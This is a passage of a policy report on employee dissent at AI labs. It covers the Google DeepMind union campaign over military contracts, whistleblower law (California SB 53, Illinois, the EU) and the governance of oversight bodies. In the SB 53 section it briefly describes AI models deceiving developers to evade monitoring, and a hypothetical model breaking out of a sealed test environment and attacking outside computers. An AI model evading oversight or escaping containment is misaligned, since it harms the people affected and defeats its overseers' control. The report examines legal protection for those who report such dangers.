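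Google refused voluntary recognition on 19 May but offered to talk through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. The offer opened 20 working days of negotiation, which the two sides could extend, as Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explains. The talks failed. John Chadfield of the CWU complained that managers had sent the matter to human resources staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith from the start.

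On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the independent tribunal that decides recognition disputes. At the start of December, Steinhorn wrote that employees would vote soon. There was no public sign that the committee had accepted the application or scheduled a ballot, so Google DeepMind still had no recognised union.

### How statutory recognition works

The committee describes the procedure in its guide, *Statutory Recognition*, which covers applications received from 30 October 2026. The main steps are:

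1. The union asks the employer in writing to recognise it for a defined group of workers, called the bargaining unit. The employer has 10 working days to answer, and an offer to negotiate adds 20 more.
2. If they don't agree, the union applies to the committee, which appoints a panel of three. One member has experience of representing employers and another of representing workers. The panel has 10 working days to decide whether to accept the application. At least 10% of the bargaining unit must belong to the union, and no other union may already have bargaining rights for anyone in it.
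3. The panel spends up to 20 working days helping the two sides agree on the bargaining unit. If they can't, it chooses one itself, giving priority to what is compatible with effective management.
4. If more than half the unit are union members, the panel normally declares the union recognised without a ballot. Otherwise it must call one.
5. An independent body runs a secret ballot. The union wins if a majority of those who vote support it.
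6. The employer and the union agree on a procedure for bargaining. If they fail, the panel imposes one, which is legally enforceable.

If the two sides dispute the bargaining unit, the standard periods between application and ballot add up to about 14 weeks, including 10 working days' notice of the ballot. A vote at DeepMind could therefore easily slip to the end of February 2027 or later, and the panel can extend most of the deadlines. The CWU applied for recognition at a single Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025. More than a year later, the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) declared that the union was not entitled to it.

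According to the official notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*, unions seeking recognition no longer have to show that most of the bargaining unit would probably support it. They also no longer need the votes of 40% of everyone in the unit. Both changes took effect on 6 April 2026, a month before the unions wrote to Google.

The change made the campaign much easier to start. CWU and Unite had already run a campaign covering all of Google UK, prompted by layoffs and by concerns about pay and grievance procedures. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* told staff that the unions needed signatures to prove majority support to the committee. The committee published a page about their application in November 2025, but Google UK still had no recognised union in May 2026. At DeepMind, 10% union membership is enough for the application to pass the committee's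 test of support. The government can later cut this to as little as 2%, according to *Trade union rights*, a guide by Thompsons, a law firm that acts for unions.

Under the guide, once the panel accepts an application, neither side may dismiss, discipline or threaten a worker to influence the result. If an employer dismisses a union official for that purpose, the panel can declare the union recognised without waiting for a ballot. A case manager compares the employer's list of staff with the union's list of members without revealing to the employer who has joined.

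### What it would take to win

Reports differ on the size of the unit. Bot Mutiny gives roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn gives 1,200 employees in London. The unions would have needed 100 members in the smaller unit or 120 in the larger one to apply for recognition. They would need 501 or 601 members for a claim to recognition without a ballot.

Under the old rule, a union had to win a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 40% of the unit, which is 400 people in a unit of 1,000 or 480 in a unit of 1,200. The table shows the fewest "yes" votes needed to win at different turnouts.

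| Turnout | 1,000 staff, current rule | 1,000 staff, old rule | 1,200 staff, current rule | 1,200 staff, old rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 151 | Cannot win | 181 | Cannot win |
| 50% | 251 | 400 | 301 | 480 |
| 70% | 351 | 400 | 421 | 480 |
| 80% | 401 | 401 | 481 | 481 |

Under the old rule, the union would have lost at 30% turnout even if every voter had supported it. At 50% turnout it would have needed four-fifths of the votes, and the extra condition would have made no difference once turnout reached 80%.

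The organisers told Steinhorn they hoped that more than half of the office would vote and that most of those voters would vote "yes". If 601 of 1,200 people voted, 301 "yes" votes, from about a quarter of the staff, could win recognition for everyone. Under the old rule, 301 votes would have been 179 too few.

Under the current rule, a quarter of the staff can be enough to choose a representative for the rest. Some people will think that too few, but the 40% rule counted everyone who didn't vote as an opponent, including people who were ill, busy or indifferent. Employees who don't want a union now have to vote against it. The unions would still benefit from a high turnout, because Google could more easily dismiss the wishes of 301 people than those of 800.

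The panel could also choose a different unit. If Google persuaded it to include more departments, the unions would need support from people they might not have tried to recruit. If the unions lost a ballot, they could not apply again for the same unit for three years.

### The demands and the law

The campaigners want Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore the 2018 pledge. They also want an independent ethics oversight body and a right for individuals to refuse work on moral grounds, and none of these four demands concerns pay, hours or holidays.

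LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that the unions' formal request nevertheless covered only those three subjects, and that business strategy and corporate governance are understood to be outside bargaining. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind makes the same argument against the organisers.

DeepMind is right about what the law would force it to discuss, but it could agree to discuss more, because the committee's guide allows bargaining over "any other matters agreed by the parties". A right to refuse certain projects is the demand most likely to fit into a collective agreement, since British collective agreements can cover the allocation of work. Managers could grant this right without cancelling a contract, as long as enough other people were willing to do the work.

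An ethics oversight body would be harder to win, because Google would have to give up some control over its business. DeepMind's staff first asked for something similar in 2024, and Google had closed its external council within days of announcing it in 2019. Even if Google accepted an ethics body, it might only advise. The campaigners have not said publicly who would appoint its members or whether it could stop a contract. Without those details, the demand could lead to another council like the one in 2019.

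Of the union's demands, ending military use is the furthest from what unions ordinarily bargain over. Google's spokeswoman Jenn Crider told The New York Times in April that the company was proud to support national security alongside other AI labs and cloud companies. She said it remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Refusing military work could seriously harm a company's business. When Anthropic declined a similar deal, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products.

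### What a union could still do for a dissenter

If a DeepMind engineer is called to a disciplinary hearing for refusing to adapt a model for a military customer, British law already lets her bring a union official or a colleague, whether or not Google recognises a union. The companion can put her case but can't answer questions for her. Recognition would make it easier to find a companion who knows the company, since employers must give the representatives of a recognised union paid time off for their duties and training.

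These representatives would also compare cases. If managers warned one engineer for refusing military work and dismissed another for the same thing, a representative who attended both hearings would notice, even if the two engineers had never discussed it. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October had no such representative.

Bargaining would also create regular meetings that managers could not stop attending. Union officials could raise ethical concerns there, even if Google were free to refuse to discuss them, and their objections could go into the minutes. A director or regulator who later asked whether anyone had warned the company would have a dated record. Staff who take their concerns to the human resources department have less control over which records it keeps.

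A German works council would give DeepMind employees more information. Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, staff can elect a council in any workplace with at least five permanent employees, without a union first winning recognition. The employer must consult the council in good time about planned working methods, including the use of AI, and must hear its views before every dismissal, or the dismissal is invalid. In companies with more than 100 employees, a committee chosen by the works council also receives information about the company's finances and plans.

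With a German works council, the engineer's employer would have had to explain its reasons to elected colleagues before dismissing her. The council usually can't prevent a dismissal by objecting to it, and it cannot veto a military contract or call a strike. British employees can also request information and consultation arrangements, but these are weaker and don't include a hearing before each dismissal.

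### Google's position and the staff who disagree

Google says it values direct dialogue with its employees and respects their right to decide whether to join a union. In May, it told staff that their choice would not affect how it treated them, according to *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*, an article on the Croatian news site tportal that cites the Guardian. Employees, however, told Steinhorn that DeepMind first tried to discourage them by claiming that unions were undemocratic. They also said management had recently become "timid" about opposing the campaign.

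Some staff do not want a union. Google's spokesman Tom Hewett told WIRED that the company had listened both to employees who wanted to unionise and to "those opposed". He did not say how many were opposed or why, and they do not appear to have organised publicly. Some may object because a recognised union bargains for everyone in the unit, including staff who support work for the American military or think a highly paid researcher can negotiate better alone. They might also dislike a union that campaigns on Gaza in their name. The ballot will probably be the first good evidence of how many staff are opposed.

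The organisers may also have quiet supporters. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had helped with the union drive, resigned in October after three years at DeepMind. She told the BBC that people feared retaliation and felt watched, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google replied that it had dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation.

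Liguori also published DeepMind's contract for researchers, which contains a lifelong non-disparagement clause. OpenAI had a similar ban in its exit papers until May 2024, but DeepMind's researchers accept theirs when they take the job. Liguori told Steinhorn that she had found no other frontier lab with such a restrictive clause. Steinhorn, whose article is sympathetic to the campaign, reports that DeepMind is considering removing the lifelong ban from existing contracts.

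Google also faces a claim of unfair dismissal. A DeepMind researcher of Palestinian origin, who belongs to the CWU's technology branch, says the company dismissed them for protesting against its work for the Israeli government. Google disputes this, according to tportal. The two sides have not published enough evidence for outsiders to judge. It would help to know what reason Google gave at the time and whether it had dismissed others for the same conduct who had not protested.

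### What open letters have changed

Employees can publish an open letter without holding a ballot or going to a tribunal, and if it fails, they don't have to wait three years to try again. Their letters at Google have had very different results.

| Letter | Signatories | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Thousands at Google | Withdraw from the Pentagon project | Google gave up the contract and adopted its pledge |
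| DeepMind staff, May 2024 | About 200 at DeepMind | End military access and create a governance body | No meaningful response, according to a signatory |
| Classified military work, April 2026 | About 600 at Google | Stay out of classified military work | Google signed the Pentagon deal |

The 2026 letter had three times as many signatures as the one in 2024 but came from a much larger workforce. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, wrote that senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign the Pentagon contract. He left in June because Google signed it, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. The contract restricts domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but there is no public evidence that Google added these terms because of the letter.

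The restrictions may also be hard to enforce. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who resigned in October, said Google seemed to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and little ability to see them. If he is right, even a manager who agreed with the signatories could do little about a particular operation once the contract began.

Employees told Nolan that they had lost influence since the Maven protests because of layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI. Google may also have wanted this contract more. In 2018 it faced thousands of signatures and several resignations while competing hard for engineers. By 2026 several rivals had signed similar deals, so Google would have lost more by withdrawing and been less likely to change what the Pentagon could do.

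*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter on slowing AI development, differed from appeals to end a contract, which a company can do by itself. A slowdown would work much better if the company's competitors joined. The term "pacing" may help people discuss the problem, but the letter doesn't oblige any lab to slow down.

Companies can also leave a letter unanswered, and its signatories then have no further claim on the company's time unless they organise another one. If Google recognised a union, it would have a legal duty to meet the union's representatives, at least about pay, and they could raise issues again at later meetings.

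### The bargaining power of scarce researchers

DeepMind would struggle to replace its researchers, which gives them an advantage that most union members lack. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and that its human resources staff worry about people leaving. AI also changes so quickly that a new recruit might take months to learn a system that is about to become obsolete. A leading researcher who refuses a military project may therefore get a quiet transfer, while a recruiter or office worker might lose their job for refusing.

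Researchers can also use this power more easily on their own, without a union, by telling their manager that they have another offer. But a private arrangement for one person leaves the contract in place, and someone else will probably do the work. The arrangement may even help the company by removing the most persistent objector from the project.

A resignation can bring publicity, as Liguori's did, but it also leaves the campaign with one fewer supporter. Only people who were in the bargaining unit on the day the committee received the application can vote, and Liguori had left about three weeks earlier.

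Organised researchers could do more damage. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that the campaigners have considered "research strikes", in which staff would abstain from work likely to improve important products such as the Gemini assistant. If 50 people who understood a model's training stopped improving it for a month, Google could lose ground to its rivals. According to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, Liguori told interviewers that petitions had not been enough and that "we should have gone on strike this year".

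A strike over military contracts would be legally risky. British law protects strikers only if the union has balloted its members and the dispute is mainly about employment matters, such as pay, discipline or the allocation of work. A demand for the right to refuse military projects might qualify, but a demand that Google cancel its Pentagon contract probably would not. The right to refuse is therefore the more practical aim, though it would do less to change how Google's AI is used.

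The organisers hope staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain will follow their example. They also think they should act soon, before AI can do enough of their work for companies to claim researchers are replaceable too.

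## What the law gives a dissenting employee

No frontier lab has a recognised union, so an employee who thinks her company is taking a dangerous risk usually has to rely on whistleblower law. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, the main AI statute is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It strongly protects a fairly small group of employees if they report their concerns to the government or to certain people inside the company.

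### Who can report, and about what

SB 53 mostly concerns what AI companies must publish, but it also added a chapter on whistleblowers to California's labour code. The chapter protects a "covered employee", meaning "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a developer losing control of a model that then injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The definition almost certainly covers a researcher who tests models for hacking skills, but probably not a product designer who notices that a model has them.

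A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
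- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

She doesn't have to allege that anyone has broken the law, which partly answers the "right to warn" letter's complaint about ordinary whistleblower laws.

But the definition leaves out many serious worries because it only covers harm from a single incident. A chatbot that makes thousands of lonely people dependent on it may do great harm without any such incident. SB 53 also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so it would not help an engineer who objected to the Pentagon's lawful use of a model.

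A covered employee can also report a violation of SB 53's safety rules, even if nobody is in danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a large company skips a test that its framework requires, it breaks state law, and a covered employee can report it.

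Companies can rewrite their frameworks, though, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI's framework under this law omits the main duties of its Safety Advisory Group, so an employee who reported that managers had bypassed the group might not be describing a violation.

The product designer still has some protection. Section 1102.5 of the labour code, an older provision that SB 53 leaves in place, covers employees generally when they report violations of the law. She could report the skipped test under that section, but her claim to protection would be much weaker if she reported a danger that was legal.

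### One concern, three recipients

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco, whose job makes her a covered employee, tests whether a large lab's new model can break out of a sealed test environment. The model succeeds in three of 20 attempts, and in one of them it begins attacking outside computers. The company plans to release the model next week. The engineer has good reason to believe a released copy could do more than $1 billion of damage, and she sets out her results in a two-page memo.

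SB 53 protects her if she sends the memo to California's attorney general or a federal authority. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the memo reveals the danger, but she doesn't have to be right or tell the company first.

SB 53 protects her equally if she gives the memo to her manager, because he has authority over her, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Giving it to a friend on another team who has no such authority isn't protected, even if he understands the test.

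SB 53 does not protect her if she sends the memo to an outside evaluation group, even one that has a contract with the company. The group may understand her results better than anyone in the attorney general's office, but the statute's list of recipients doesn't include evaluators, journalists or independent safety organisations. She might still be safe if the company had authorised her to share such results, but she would then be relying on its permission, and she and the company might disagree about what that covered.

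This case is invented. Whether SB 53 protected anything done by the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 would depend on facts that are not public.

### Proving retaliation

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that almost no one can prove retaliation in a case like a contested dismissal at OpenAI, which they discuss, and that everyone still at the company takes note. SB 53 tries to address this by requiring the employer to prove more.

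Suppose the engineer writes to the attorney general on 1 March and the company fires her on 20 March, citing missed deadlines. She first has to show by a preponderance of the evidence that her report was a contributing factor. This means showing that it more likely than not played a part in the firing, even if it wasn't the main reason. An email in which an executive complains about the report might be enough.

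The company then has to prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A written warning from January about her missed deadlines would help. If three colleagues had missed the same deadlines and kept their jobs, the company would struggle to prove this.

She can also ask a court for temporary relief while the case continues, which might keep her in her job. She only has to show reasonable cause to believe the company broke the rule, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court may order the company to pay her lawyers.

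Her position is weaker if she also sent the memo to the evaluation group. The company could argue that it dismissed her for that disclosure, which SB 53 doesn't protect. The court would then have to decide whether the company would have dismissed her even if she had never written to the attorney general.

### The anonymous channel

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report these dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. Each month, the company must update the employee who made the report on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

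This makes it harder for managers to keep a report from the directors, but the directors may still not see it for up to three months. In the engineer's case, the company could have the model on the market for nearly twelve weeks before the directors read her memo. The duty also covers only the developer's own directors, so Anthropic's trustees have no right under SB 53 to see the reports. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano have no such right either, because they are not directors of the OpenAI company, although Kolter's rights as an observer should let him see them.

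An employee can use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If she reports an honest hunch and her managers work out who she is, she may have less protection than she expected.

Companies must tell covered employees about their rights, either with workplace notices or in writing every year. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticizes the law but welcomes this requirement and the protection for internal reports.

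Companies don't have to publish their whistleblowing policies, so outsiders can compare only what each company discloses. OpenAI has published its full policy, Anthropic has published the basic terms of its whistleblowing channel, and Google has described its rules to reporters only in general terms. A company with an unpublished policy may still treat whistleblowers well, but someone considering a job there has no way to check.

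From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised totals each year of the reports received from covered employees. These figures may give outsiders their first rough idea of how many people use the law.

### Contractors, advisers and outside directors

Earlier versions of SB 53 also protected contractors, but amendments removed them, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Winshell (2025) argued in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late changes had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry wanted.

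The narrower definition excludes many of the people whom companies invite to check their work. METR's staff at Anthropic, for example, are not Anthropic employees. If one of them reported a danger to the attorney general and Anthropic ended her access, she could not use SB 53 to get it back. A member of OpenAI's well-being council whose appointment lapsed would be in the same position, because council members are advisers rather than employees.

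Outside directors are generally not employees. They receive reports under SB 53, but the statute would not protect a director who lost her seat after taking a report to the attorney general. Directors have other protections, since they can see company records and nobody manages them day to day. Advisers and contractors have much less protection.

### Illinois, New York and Washington

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies much of California's chapter. It has the same definition of a covered employee and adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of recipients. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

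California's SB 53 already contains the anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), presents as Illinois's advance on California. Illinois's version is weaker because it doesn't shift the burden of proof or provide for legal fees. The Illinois Act also creates no private right to sue, and retaliation is not among the offences that carry a civil penalty. An employee who lost her job would apparently have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

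New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents promptly, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found no whistleblower provisions in it. Like Illinois's law, it bars private lawsuits, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has invited workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. If a company retaliates against an employee for doing so, she will have to rely on the state's general employment law.

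A federal law could reduce these differences between states. Three Republican senators, including Chuck Grassley, and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It would protect reports of security weaknesses that might let foreigners steal AI technology, violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

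Twenty-two outside groups signed a letter backing the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. It was still pending in November, and there was no public sign by December that it had passed. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both chambers. Since the bill has sponsors from both parties, someone could reintroduce it, but its supporters would have to start again.

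Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced in the House in July. It would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to its co-author's office (cited in Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By September it had not had a hearing. It is unclear whether the act would affect SB 53's whistleblower chapter, which is part of California's labour code. If it did, and Congress had not passed Grassley's bill, employees could lose protection they already have.

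### The European Union

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers many subjects. Since 2 August 2026 it has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, according to a guide by Koivula and Koch. The directive protects contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers as well as employees. Article 4 also names shareholders and non-executive directors, so the directive covers most of the people whom SB 53 leaves out.

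Under the directive, an employer has to show that a dismissal, transfer or pay cut had nothing to do with the report, according to the German article *Whistleblower & KI-Sicherheit*. Companies with at least 50 employees must set up internal reporting channels. A researcher with no contractual link to the company can still report a breach but isn't automatically protected against retaliation.

The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, also runs an online whistleblowing tool for people professionally connected to the companies that make them. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says they can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The office aims to acknowledge a report within seven working days and decide within 14 whether it can handle the case. It gives feedback within three months,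 or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

Using the tool does not in itself give an employee legal protection. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) advises that the EU's rules on retaliation apply to people whose contracts are under EU law. A San Francisco engineer with a Californian contract could send her memo to the AI Office but would have to rely mainly on its confidentiality. A DeepMind researcher with an English contract would have to rely on British law.

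The directive also protects people who go public in some situations, such as when the public interest is urgent or they risk retaliation. An engineer with a French contract who published her memo might therefore have some protection that SB 53 would never give her. But the directive protects reports of breaches of EU law, so she would need to connect the danger to a breach.

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | Status in December 2026 |
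|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees who deal with critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | In force |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same group | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nobody specifically | No whistleblower provisions | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU directive and AI Act | Employees, contractors, applicants, former workers and others | Breaches of the AI Act | In force for AI since 2 August 2026 |
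| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law and failures to respond to specific dangers | Not passed |

### Board committees and outside auditors

Lawmakers and the White House have also tried to strengthen the bodies that might receive an employee's warning. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

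Each company promised to set up internal controls and empower a team to check that they work. It also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" and to designate "an independent committee of the board of directors", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The committee receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

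The committee could be useful because the auditor reports to it as well as to managers, so executives can't easily keep bad findings from the board. But the four commitments don't define what makes a director independent or give the committee power to stop a release. OpenAI already had a committee with that power, so the accord adds little there on this point.

The government does not appoint a common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and each company evidently chooses its own. The commitments don't mention payment, so presumably the company pays. Koch and two co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers or have worked at a frontier lab, argue that a company under such a voluntary system can share what it likes and hide the rest. The accord's signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

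An Illinois law requires each large developer, from 2028, to hire a third-party auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the state's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the results.

These limits stop a company from offering an auditor a bonus for a clean report. The company can still hire a different auditor the next year, so an auditor who wants to keep a large client has a reason to report favorably. A state agency could have removed that incentive by choosing the auditors and charging companies for them, but it would have needed to know which of the few qualified groups did good work.

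The company must show the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it can insist on secrecy, require the auditor to read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and it must explain its redactions as far as secrecy allows. The penalty for failing to have an audit is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, which is not much for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

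The audit provision most promising for dissenters requires the auditor to assess the company's internal controls, including whether the company has empowered the senior staff responsible for them. An auditor could look into whether managers routinely overrule their safety committee. But Illinois does not require a board safety committee, and the compulsory audit does not cover the Act's whistleblower rules. The audit tests whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

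### Leaks, security and false accusations

Companies have some reason to worry about these laws. A report about a dangerous model may describe how to misuse it, and an employee who dislikes her manager might invent a safety concern before a bad performance review.

SB 53 deals with leaks mainly by limiting who can receive a protected disclosure. California also exempts employees' reports from its public records law. The attorney general may pass the reports to other parts of government but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The yearly report on whistleblowing must leave out anything that would compromise any of the three. These safeguards make it much harder to argue that the engineer's memo to the attorney general would help a rival or a spy.

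Limiting the engineer to officials and her own company also has a drawback. The attorney general's staff may need an outside expert to understand the memo, and the engineer can't safely choose one for them. A legislature could add approved evaluation groups to the list of recipients and require them to keep the information secret, as Illinois lets companies require of auditors. The engineer could then take the memo to one of these groups, and technical secrets would still be protected.

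Security also explains why SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. This may be sensible for classified work, but an employee who cannot read the contract may not know whether it affects her rights. According to *Whistleblower & KI-Sicherheit*, the EU directive does not protect someone who hacks into a system to collect evidence, and in AI safety research authorised testing can be hard to distinguish from unauthorised access.

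SB 53 guards against false accusations by requiring an employee to have reasonable cause for her report. An employee who made up a danger would not meet that requirement, and she would also have to show that her report contributed to the company's action against her. Even a court order protecting her doesn't stop the company from disciplining or dismissing her for unrelated conduct. The higher standard of proof could still make managers wary of dismissing a poor performer who had recently made a report. They can reduce the risk by recording performance problems as they arise, before anyone has complained.

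## Which rules on membership, records and removal protect dissent

Whistleblower law may help an employee after her company punishes her, but companies write most of the rules for their own boards and committees. The table compares eight of these bodies on the five questions about independence. It also lists their binding powers and what happened to their critics.

| Body | Who chooses members? | Who pays? | What do they see? | What may they publish? | Who can remove them? | Binding power | What happened to critics |
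|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | A founder, later an executive | Nobody, later DeepMind | Nearly everything at DeepMind Health | Anything, later with five days' notice | DeepMind, when terms end | None | Google closed the panel |
| Google's 2019 council | Google | Unclear | Never tested | Google planned one report | Google | None | Google closed the council |
| Axon's ethics board | Axon | Axon | Most plans, but not the last one | Reports and statements | Unclear | None | Nine members resigned |
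| OpenAI's 2023 board | Existing directors | Outside directors held no equity | What executives told them | Anything, but they gave few reasons | A majority of directors | Could dismiss the chief executive | Three of the four left the board |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders | OpenAI | Internal test results | Unclear | Company leaders | None | Unknown |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | Unclear | Company briefings | Proceedings are confidential | The Foundation's board | Can delay releases | No known dissent |
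| OpenAI's well-being council | OpenAI | Unclear | What OpenAI briefs it on | Unclear | OpenAI | None | OpenAI shelved the plan they opposed |
| Anthropic's Trust | Existing trustees, who consult Anthropic | Trustees hold no equity | Notice of some major actions | No minutes or votes so far | Other trustees, when terms end | Elects most directors | No known dissent |

None of these bodies has published a minority report, and Axon's was the only one whose members revealed a split vote. The company's leaders or the existing members chose each body's members. The bodies differ most in their formal powers, but those powers did little to protect critics. The directors who dismissed Altman had more formal power than anyone else in the table, and three of the four lost their seats within two weeks.

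Google closed two bodies, Axon's critics resigned, and OpenAI's directors left as part of a deal. No company formally expelled a member for their views, so a ban on doing so would not have kept any of them in place. A company that offers this protection also needs to promise not to dissolve the body, bypass it or let critics' terms lapse instead.

### Who chooses the members

Managers can appoint a body quickly, and they know what expertise it needs, but they may choose people they find easy to work with. Schuett and colleagues suggest having a special formation committee with enough time and knowledge make the first appointments. Meta used one for its Oversight Board, whereas Axon's directors appointed the company's ethics board.

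A body that chooses its own new members can keep managers' allies out, but it may become closed to outsiders. Meta's Oversight Board partly deals with this by letting the public suggest candidates, although a committee of existing members proposes whom to appoint.

An outside party that appoints board members, such as a regulator or a university, has less reason to please the company. But it may know little about AI, lose interest after the first appointments or use a seat to reward an ally. The attorneys general of California and Delaware avoided these problems by setting conditions for OpenAI's directors and letting OpenAI choose them.

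Employees could elect a member whom managers would never have picked, but that member would have to represent the staff, most of whom may want a faster release or a higher share price. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees wanted Altman back, and many had shares to sell. A director they had elected would probably have voted to keep him.

Since each method can fail, a company could combine them. On a body of seven, for example, managers might appoint three members, employees two and an outside institution two. The managers' appointees could then win a vote only by persuading at least one other member. Having two members from each of the other groups also makes it less likely that a critic will be alone.

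### The effect of one ally

In the 1950s, the American social psychologist Solomon Asch studied how people behave when everyone around them is wrong. He put students in groups of seven to nine for what he said was a vision test. Each student looked at a line and said aloud which of three others was the same length. All but one of the students in each group were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer before the real participant spoke.

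People who judged the lines without this pressure made mistakes less than 1% of the time. In the groups, the 123 participants gave the majority's wrong answer in 36.8% of the rounds where the others lied. About a quarter never gave in.

Asch then added a partner who answered correctly, and participants gave in only about a quarter as often, in roughly 9% of those rounds. Even a partner who gave a different wrong answer helped, so breaking the group's unanimity accounted for much of the benefit. When the partner joined the majority partway through, participants' errors rose sharply again. If boards work in a similar way, a company that removes one of two critics may also silence the other.

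A company may not get the same benefit by telling a member to play devil's advocate. In studies published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues compared groups in which one person sincerely held a minority view with groups in which someone was assigned to argue for it. The sincere dissenters led their groups to produce more and better solutions. Devil's advocates were less effective, even when they argued for something they believed, and they tended to make people think of more reasons for the view they already held.

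These experiments involved people who met briefly and had little to lose. Asch asked a question with an obvious answer, but a safety board often has to interpret tests on which experts disagree. Nemeth's team measured people's thoughts and proposals, not whether a company later avoided an accident. Board members might resist pressure better than students because companies choose them for their judgment, or they might resist it less because they want another term.

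The experiments therefore can't show how often a board member will give in, or how many critics a board needs. They do suggest that a company should avoid appointing only one critic, and should not count a devil's advocate as a critic. Members would also do well to write down their views before the chair speaks, since Asch's participants conformed much less when they could answer privately.

### Minutes that preserve a disagreement

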